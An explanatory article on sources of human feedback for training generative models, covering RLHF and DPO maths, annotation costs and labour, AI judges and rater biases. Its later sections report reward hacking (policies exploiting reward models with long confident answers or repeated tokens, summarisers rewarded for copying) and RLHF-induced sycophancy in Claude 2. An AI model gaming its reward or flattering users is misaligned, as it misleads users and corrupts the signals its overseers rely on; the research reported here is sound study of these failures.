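# Sources of human feedback for training generative models: paid annotation, discriminators and user behaviour

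## What human feedback is and how a model learns from it

In machine learning, human feedback is evidence of people's preferences that developers use to train a model. It matters most for generative models, which produce text, images or code, because no formula defines a good essay or a helpful reply. But people can compare two replies, and developers can turn many such comparisons into a numerical score, then train the model to increase it. The best-known method for doing this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came to public attention with ChatGPT's release in 2022. Human feedback comes from three main sources: people hired to judge outputs, collections of good human work, and the behaviour of people using a released product.

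### Why imitation is not enough

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues text in the manner of its sources. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code among the things such a model imitates. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which presents OpenAI's InstructGPT models, points out that predicting the next token on a web page is also a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening words of a sentence about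 the US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

Developers can narrow the gap by continuing the training on good answers written by people. This is still imitation, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives three reasons why it falls short. The training objective does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including poor ones. And a model writing on its own continues from its own earlier words instead of a person's, so it can drift into situations that the training data never covered. A comparison between answers, unlike a demonstration, also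 shows what kind of answer to avoid. People also usually find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Stiennon's group measured the difference on summaries of Reddit posts. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons wrote summaries that labelers preferred to the original posters' own 61% of the time, versus 43% for a model ten times larger trained by imitation alone. Length explains some of this, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries; controlling for it lowered their score against the human summaries by about 5%. Ouyang and colleagues later found that labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In both studies, the hired labelers who judged the outputs resembled those whose comparisons had trained the models, which could have inflated the results. However, labelers who had produced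 no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

### From a judgment to a score

The approach predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software to control simulated robots and play Atari games by showing people pairs of short clips of its behaviour and using their choices as feedback. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the software's interactions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text and found that 5,000 comparisons were enough to change a model's style.

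A stored comparison covers only the two outputs that somebody looked at, and training needs a score for outputs that nobody has seen. Most developers bridge this gap with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each output a hidden score r and makes the outcome of a comparison depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. If A scores 0.8 higher than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.449), so A wins about 69% of the time; a gap of 2 gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves them unchanged, and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The formula also requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. When people disagree because they want different things, the model treats the disagreement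 as noise around one shared score. Lambert describes the model as a useful approximation that often works well.

A reward model is a second model that learns to produce these scores. Developers typically take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They show it a prompt with two answers, one that a person chose and one that the person rejected, and adjust it to reduce the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model currently scores answer A 0.8 higher than answer B and the rater also chose A, the loss is 0.37 and the adjustment is small. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.17 and the adjustment to the score gap is more than twice as strong. Training on a large set of preference data (records of which outputs people judged or chose as better) yields a model that can score new answers. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Raters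 often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly discard the strength before training and keep only which answer was preferred.

### From a score to a changed model

In the reinforcement-learning stage the generative model, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to a stock of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage needs prompts but no new human labels. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

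R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

where π is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, π_start is the probability under the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become twice as probable costs 0.69β; one that has become twenty times as probable costs 3β. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. Most RLHF implementations still used it in 2026, according to Lambert.

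*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its derivation starts from a known result: for any reward, the policy that best balances reward against drift gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_start) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to one prompt share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss becomes

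−log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen)/π_start(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_start(rejected)])

Developers can then train the policy on stored pairs with ordinary gradient steps. This is simple, but the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, so the probability of the chosen answer can fall as long as that of the rejected one falls further. The pairs also usually come from earlier or different models, not from the policy as it changes. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better in several controlled comparisons, but he holds that the data often matters far more than the choice of algorithm. Direct methods remain in wide use.

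### When there is no pair

Much feedback rates one output at a time, as when a user gives a single reply a thumbs-up. The reward model then predicts the probability of a yes, P(yes) = sigmoid(s(x, y)), where s is its raw score for the answer. The loss, called binary cross-entropy, is −log P(yes) when the label is yes and −log(1 − P(yes)) when it is no. A raw score of 0.8 again gives 69%, but this is now the predicted chance that one answer gets a yes, rather than the chance that it is preferred to another. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model at Meta in this way to predict heart reactions, alongside a conventional helpfulness model trained on annotators' pairwise comparisons.

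Unlike a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, a single label does not control for the prompt. The reward model's predicted chance of a click therefore reflects anything that makes people click, including the topic and mood of the conversation. An effect that depends only on the prompt is harmless because it raises the scores of all answers to that prompt equally. But if the conversations that attract clicks also share a tone, the reward model may score that tone highly, and the policy can then adopt it everywhere. A missing click is also ambiguous, since the user may have disliked the reply or may never click.

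Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a counterpart to direct preference optimisation for single labels in *KTO* (2024). It is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh losses against gains. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the calculation. The method takes the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model and compares it with a reference point. Desirable answers add value when their log-ratio is above that point, and undesirable answers add value when theirs is below it. Each group has its own weight. In its developers' experiments, KTO matched or outperformed pair-based methods. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that for a simple yes/no classifier, KTO reduces to a variant of logistic regression, which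 makes it similar to the cross-entropy rule above.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

A reward model is an approximation, and training searches for whatever scores highest under it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of continuing that search. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

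They fitted curves to this decline as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed d(a − bd), where a and b are fitted constants. That curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, the fit was d(a − b log d). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it also held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

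Part of the cause is selection on error. If the proxy score is true quality plus noise, picking the highest score selects for lucky noise as well as quality. When quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real. Such noise would slow the improvement but never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues concluded that noise that breaks these assumptions, or some other mechanism, must also be involved. One possible mechanism is that a policy far from its starting point produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Known cases include long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

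More comparisons and larger reward models raised the gold score in these experiments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely beat chance. The effect of the drift penalty is less clear. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance from the starting model, but Gao and colleagues found that it only had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They measured this in one setup and warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that their work did not produce an explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

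The exact curves may not carry over to human judgments, because the gold score comes from a model, but the pattern has appeared elsewhere. In an experiment at Anthropic that Lambert describes, researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, a policy's gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that direct preference optimisation and similar methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

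Better reward models would not fix every failure, because the human judgments they learn from can be wrong. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on 60,000 comparisons, and the summarisers copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers, who may have relied on simple rules of thumb, still judged these summaries favourably. A reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would still have rewarded the copying.

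### Who judges, and what they judge

The judgments from each of the three sources differ from what people want in their own way. Paid annotation consists of judgments, rankings or rewrites by people who follow written guidelines, and it usually supplies pairs. A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell reference examples, usually human work, from a model's outputs. People choose the examples but don't have to rate each output. User behaviour ranges from voting on a reply to coming back the next day.

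Discussions of these sources often fail to separate who gives the feedback from which quality they judge. A developer can ask a paid rater which of two replies is more engaging, or ask a user which is more accurate. Stiennon and colleagues had hired labelers score summaries separately for coverage, accuracy and coherence, but unpaid people could answer the same questions. Han and colleagues argue for user signals because annotators' priorities may differ from those of everyday users. However, their helpfulness reward comes from annotators judging helpfulness, while their heart-reaction reward reflects whatever moves users to leave a heart. Because both the judge and the quality change, a difference in the resulting models cannot show that users and annotators want different things. Paid annotation calls for similar care, since Ouyang and colleagues describe it as fitting a model to the stated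 preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

The terms "explicit" and "implicit" are similarly confusing. Han's group call heart reactions implicit, although a user has to press and hold a reply and then select the heart. Research on recommender systems uses the word more narrowly. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023), for example, applies it to clicks, views, purchases and time spent. Below, explicit feedback means a deliberate evaluation, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers, whoever gives it. Implicit feedback means behaviour that developers read as an evaluation although people do not intend it as one, such as continuing a chat or keeping an edit. Lambert counts regenerating an answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message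 as implicit. The first two fit this definition. An angry message is closer to explicit criticism, although a developer has to interpret it before it yields a label.

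## How paid annotation is organised and what it costs

Paid annotation usually involves three parties: a developer that wants judgments of its model's outputs, a data vendor such as Scale AI that recruits raters, and the raters themselves, who are mostly contractors. OpenAI documented the process for InstructGPT in 2022, and Meta did so for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. The contracts that Lambert describes in 2026 involve similar steps.

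### Choosing and instructing the raters

In their 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. The researchers and Scale's raters chose the same option only 38% of the time in a sentiment task and 46% of the time for summaries, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates before hiring about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the replies. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. They kept the team small so that they could answer contractors'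 questions in a shared chat room.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests that Meta gave candidate annotators. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions, mainly on sensitive topics and ranking answers, and candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In the third, they graded and ranked answers and had to agree with Meta's staff on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the fourth, they wrote at least six responses for Meta to mark. Both companies therefore selected people who already judged much as their own researchers did.

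OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It also dropped a question about whether an output was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the output. Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, since detailed bomb-making instructions could count as helpful but would be unsafe.

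### Making one comparison

A comparison starts with a prompt. OpenAI's raters wrote the first prompts because few customers were sending instructions to GPT-3. Later prompts came mostly from customers trying out early InstructGPT models on a web page, where OpenAI notified them that it could train on what they typed. OpenAI removed personal information and near-duplicates and kept no more than about 200 prompts from each customer. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, and raters wrote the other 6,623. Meta's raters wrote a prompt at the start of every task.

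Next, the rater sees the outputs, which in OpenAI's case were four to nine answers to each prompt. The rater scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for specific faults such as invented facts, and then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. Without ties, a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Each answer appears in several of these pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

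Meta showed only two answers, generated by different versions of the model with different amounts of randomness. The rater picked one and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Developers commonly discard this information, but Meta added it to the reward model's loss as a margin m, which was larger for stronger preferences:

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

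If m were 1, a score gap of 0.8 in the right direction would give a loss of 0.80 instead of 0.37, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, Anthropic's researchers instead left out comparisons with the weakest level of preference in 2022 and gave the rest equal weight. Weak preferences are harder to learn from. On Meta's safety data, the safety reward model predicted the rater's choice for 94.3% of "significantly better" pairs, but only 55.3% of pairs in the weakest category.

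The last step is a quality check. A second rating costs as much as the first, and OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons. Where OpenAI measured agreement, raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time; random guessing between two options, with no ties, would give 50%. A separate group that had not taken the screening test reached 77.3%, so screening alone does not explain the agreement. At Meta, content managers reviewed annotations by hand, corrected small faults themselves, and sent back work that needed major changes, with comments.

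### Delivering the data

Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the model being trained changes. Before each new round of tuning, raters judged outputs from the latest version of the model, known as on-policy data. Collecting such data makes the raters' schedule depend on the training team's. In total, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons and trained five successive versions of the chat model.

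Meta also bought 27,540 written demonstrations before it stopped collecting them. The team checked 180 examples and found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so it moved more of the annotation effort to comparisons. *Llama 2* reports that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different model performance.

Lambert describes a fairly small contract in 2026 as worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks. The customer and the vendor refine the instructions in the first weeks, and the customer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. A team whose training system is not ready by then has to keep paying for judgments of outputs from a model it does not trust. Customers must book experts in mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and some vendors have delivered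 what they promised only after threats of legal or financial action. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never goes into developers' final models.

### From crowd workers to experts

As models improved, fewer people could find their mistakes or write better answers. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, training on ordinary ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Developers have since paid professionals to write similar tests for other kinds of work.

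Often the test is a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to one prompt. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric's hard rules require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, while its softer principles cover matters such as engaging language. During training, an AI judge scores the model's answers against the list, and the score serves as the reward. If each of the five hard rules counted for two points and each of the five principles for one, an answer that met every rule and three principles would score 13 out of 15. Unlike a comparison, a rubric can be reused for every answer the model generates to that prompt, which can justify spending hours of an expert's time on it.

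Experts also write demonstrations and look for problems that the model cannot solve. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on the pay of doctors and lawyers who train AI, describes specialists who write clinical cases, legal questions or mathematical problems, then correct the model's wrong answers. Such problems are becoming harder to find. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for the vendor Surge AI, writes problems that he expects no model to solve for two years, but ChatGPT solves them in half an hour.

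A third product is the task environment, which is simulated software where a model attempts a job and can learn from the result without a person rating each attempt. In July 2026 Mercor, a vendor that specialises in experts, announced that it was buying Deeptune, which designs such environments.

### What raters earn and vendors take

Most public figures on pay come from advertisements or from the vendors themselves. Many concern Mercor, which was founded in 2023 as a recruitment company. Dagens PS collected Mercor's advertised rates and an industry average that Mercor had compiled from job sites. Higher offers have appeared since. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October.

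| Work | Hourly pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's compilation |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's compilation |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Advertisements |
| Finance experts at Mercor | $60–180 | Advertisements |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | Advertisements |
| Average at Mercor | $111 | Company website |
| Attorneys, highest advertised rate | $400 | Advertisements found by PYMNTS |

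Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). The article summarises a report by The Information, whose figures come from a financial document and are unaudited. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its income to contractors. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor's dependence on a few customers is a risk. Meta, for example, suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March.

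Mercor says on its website that it pays out more than $4 million a day. This is roughly plausible given the leaked revenue, since June's sales corresponded to $2 billion a year, and two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day. In February, the Ukrainian finance site Мінфін, citing Business Insider, reported payments of over $1.5 million a day in *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026).

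The size of the workforce depends on who is counted. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has put the network at over 100,000 people, and TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* repeats a company claim of more than five million. Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to a Fast Company report cited by Dagens PS.

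### Working conditions

A high hourly rate does not guarantee a steady income. A writer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya lost her marketing work to AI and then joined a Mercor project. She had to pass a background check and an interview with an AI system, and install monitoring software on her computer. Hundreds of people on the project were writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria, and each task took hours. Nobody told her which company's model she was training. The work stopped after two days, and several days later a supervisor announced that the project was over. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday and gave her 45 minutes between signing the contract and the first meeting. Most of the workers interviewed asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

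Business Insider heard from more than 60 data labellers around the world. According to Мінфін's summary of the report, the work can bring in thousands of dollars a month but is often monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes distressing. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found a company promising at least €26 an hour for data labelling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. Others complain online about unpaid tests and interviews that lead nowhere. One worker reported losing $3,000 in unpaid earnings when a company closed their account over alleged cheating, which the worker denies.

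These accounts cannot show how common such treatment is, because people with a grievance are more likely to come forward. Evidence gathered by an employer can overrepresent satisfied workers instead. In OpenAI's anonymous survey of its InstructGPT raters, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair, but more than half of the team did not answer. Foody calls AI training a new category of employment, in which people teach a machine a task once instead of performing it repeatedly. According to Мінфін, he was declining official comment to the press in February.

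### The price of 100,000 comparisons

The wages for a set of comparisons follow from four numbers:

cost = comparisons × raters per comparison × (minutes ÷ 60) × hourly wage

In one experiment in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, earned $18 an hour, and four of them judged each item. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the data behind a family of reward models, reports that one comparison takes between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. If one rater spends three minutes on each comparison, 100,000 comparisons take 5,000 hours and cost $90,000 in wages at $18 an hour. The table shows how the total changes with other assumptions.

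| Assumptions | Hourly wage | Time | Raters | Wages for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $18 | 3 minutes | 1 | $90,000 |
| Fastest judgments | $18 | 10 seconds | 1 | $5,000 |
| Slowest judgments | $18 | 5 minutes | 1 | $150,000 |
| More raters | $18 | 3 minutes | 4 | $360,000 |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | 3 minutes | 1 | $155,000 |
| Average Mercor expert | $111 | 3 minutes | 1 | $555,000 |
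| Expert on a long task | $111 | 1 hour | 1 | $11.1 million |

Time per task is the most important of the three assumptions because it varies most in practice, and doubling any one of them doubles the cost. Time varies by a factor of 30 within the Skywork project alone, and expert tasks can take hours. The number of raters ranges from one to four here, and the wage rises about sixfold from $18 to Mercor's average. Reported wages span a wider range overall, from €3 to $400, but developers cannot choose freely within it because a task that needs a lawyer usually also needs more of the lawyer's time.

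Wages are only part of the price. If a vendor keeps a third of its revenue, which is roughly Mercor's share, the customer pays one and a half times the wages, or $135,000 in the starting case. Writing guidelines, screening raters and discarding bad batches add to the cost. Rankings can lower it, since 2,778 rankings of nine answers contain about 100,000 pairs. If each ranking took half an hour, the wages would be $25,000, but the pairs overlap and so contain less information than 100,000 separate judgments.

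Reported spending varies just as widely. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) paid $720 for 2,000 comparisons on Mechanical Turk, or 36 cents each, and the Skywork team estimated 10 to 70 cents. At the Skywork prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $10,000 to $70,000. Lambert, writing about commercial practice in 2026, puts the price at about $1 or more for each piece of preference data and sometimes over $10 for each prompt, which implies $100,000 to more than $1 million for the same quantity. Quicker judgments probably explain part of the gap. *Peering Through Preferences* obtained 6,000 judgments for $1,000, which at $18 an hour allows 33 seconds for each.

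### When an AI model does the judging

Developers can avoid most of this cost by having an existing language model choose the better of two answers and storing its choice in place of a rater's. In Anthropic's version, called constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a model picks the answer that better fits them. Researchers call training on such judgments reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

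AI labels are much cheaper than human ones in every published estimate, although the estimates count different things. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put an AI label at 6 cents and a human one at 67 cents. The human figure came from Google Cloud's price list and left out the cost of training raters or hiring experts. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three people judging one pair cost ¥6.3, while a model could label a prompt with nine answers for ¥0.32. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, about 50,000 AI comparisons cost $100, or a fifth of a cent each. Lambert's figure for 2026 is under one cent per AI judgment.

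On everyday tasks, even early AI judges came close to human raters. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, GPT-3.5 agreed with human labels 66.5% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 67.5% of the time. The same family of models did worse on mathematics. In *HRLAIF*, they labelled only 55.6% of maths items correctly with a simple prompt, though a multi-stage procedure raised this to 80%. Later models are much more reliable judges, but an average agreement rate can hide poor performance on one kind of task, so it is not enough to justify replacing people on every kind.

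Lambert describes human preference data as noisier than AI data but less biased. Collecting more human judgments averages out random mistakes, but collecting more judgments from one model does not remove its systematic errors. This is only a rule of thumb, because human raters have shared biases too. He reports that models have largely replaced people in writing demonstrations, except for some of the hardest problems. Models can also write rubrics when given a question and a reference answer. The evidence on preference data is mixed. Academic studies find that AI labels work about as well as human ones, but leading developers still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders do not know what mix of the two those developers use.

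Some projects combine human and automatic curation. The Skywork team had people verify fewer than 500,000 pairs and curated tens of millions more automatically. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set had brought almost no improvement. The team credits human effort with most of the gains but also reports that the largest gains came in the automatic stage, so the contribution of each is hard to separate.

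People still decide the judge's criteria, which prompts the model trains on, and what counts as a correct answer in testing. They also have to decide which comparisons to send to human raters. One method, hybrid preference routing, predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels, then chooses a mixture. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), its developers tested reward models and best-of-n sampling but not policy training, so it remains unclear whether the savings carry over to the finished model.

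## Errors and biases in paid judgments

OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Mistakes alone could produce this rate if all raters held the same view of each pair of answers but each picked the wrong answer about 16% of the time. Differences in preference could also produce it if nobody made mistakes but about 16% of raters preferred the answer that everyone else rejected. More careful work would raise agreement only in the first case, so a developer needs to know why raters disagree before trying to make them agree.

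### Carelessness and real differences

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement between raters as noise if it results from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes in running the task, and as signal if raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters may have no preference and choose an answer only because the task requires it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and traced most of the disagreements to causes such as vague tasks and differences over style.

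The usual remedy for mistakes is to ask several people and keep the majority's choice. If three raters have the same preferences but each independently makes a mistake on 20% of pairs, the majority is wrong on 10.4%. With five raters the figure falls to 5.8%, but wages are five times those for a single rater.

Majority voting also erases real differences between raters. Suppose that Ana and Ben like short answers, Chloe likes detailed ones, and all three judge 100 pairs containing one answer of each kind. The short answer wins every majority vote, and a reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between its scores for the two kinds. If the developer keeps all 300 votes, the short answer wins two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, under the Bradley-Terry formula. This gap reflects how divided the raters are, but the reward model still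 ranks short answers first for everybody. The developer would need to record who cast each vote to see that Chloe consistently prefers detailed answers.

A single split vote shows little about why the raters disagreed. Three raters who hold identical views but each independently make mistakes on 20% of pairs would still split two to one on 48% of them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes this problem in HateXplain, a dataset in which three people judged whether each post was hateful or merely offensive. With so few judgments, the researchers could not tell whether a dissenting rater had a different threshold for hatefulness or had misread the post. Their results suggest that training on majority labels makes models overconfident on the posts that split the raters. The researchers expect reward models to have the same fault but have not tested this.

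The causes become easier to separate over many judgments, because mistakes are scattered while Chloe's votes follow a pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) likewise distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. Developers can use this distinction only if they keep individual votes. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the public dataset HelpSteer2 originally gave only the average score from five raters, but a later release includes each person's score. With individual scores, developers can train reward models that predict a spread of opinions. Zhang and colleagues developed methods for finding prompts on which preferences diverge, so that developers can limit those prompts' influence on training and evaluation. The developer must still decide what the model should do for Chloe.

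### Length, style and a confident tone

Extra votes do not correct biases that most raters share. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error, including repetition, factual mistakes and refusals of reasonable requests. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the request lowered them much less.

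Most of the workers were paying attention. When the researchers inserted answers to a different prompt, workers rated them below the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. Their poor general impression of the answers had probably affected their judgment of the details.

In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either cautiously or with authority. Crowd workers checked the results without seeing these instructions, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

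| Tone requested | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% of texts | 12.5% of texts |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers marked errors in authoritative texts less than a third as often as in cautious ones, whereas the researchers found errors in authoritative texts about twice as often as in cautious ones. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, which helps explain why they contained fewer errors. The researchers were checking their own experiment, so their count is not neutral, but only a large bias would produce a trend opposite to the crowd workers'.

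The workers were told to look facts up online, but they received 60 pence per pair of texts and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Assertiveness also correlated with quality ratings (0.68), although this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

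Raters in the first experiment preferred longer texts until repetition became a problem. The PRISM team, which collected preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, tried to prevent this bias by telling models to keep replies under 50 words, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). Such a limit reduces the influence of length, but the resulting data cannot teach a model when a long answer is worthwhile. Researchers can also correct for length afterwards, as Stiennon's group did with summaries. Formatting is harder to correct for because it is partly a matter of taste.

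The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels for confident errors. The researchers found nearly five times as many factual errors in the ordinary texts as the crowd workers did, which suggests that expert checking can help a great deal. A cheaper measure is to have raters check for specific errors before giving an overall score. In the first experiment, workers who did this gave quality scores that tracked almost every type of error more closely.

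### A preference for agreement

Some biases depend on what the user has said. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers differed on 23 features in each of 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the workers' choices. The model predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out data, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer workers chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%.

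The group also tested whether people would choose a false answer over a true one. They collected 266 misconceptions and paired a defence of each with an answer that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. To make the defences persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers judged each pair without looking anything up, which gave 1,330 comparisons. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

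The reward model for Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgments, had similar weaknesses. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the false answer 45% of the time. It also preferred false answers to a bare "I don't think that's right" in 95% of cases, though in these comparisons only the false answer gave any detail. Reinforcement learning against this reward model made Claude 2 more likely to praise arguments that a user liked and to repeat a user's mistakes, but it did not increase every form of sycophancy. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

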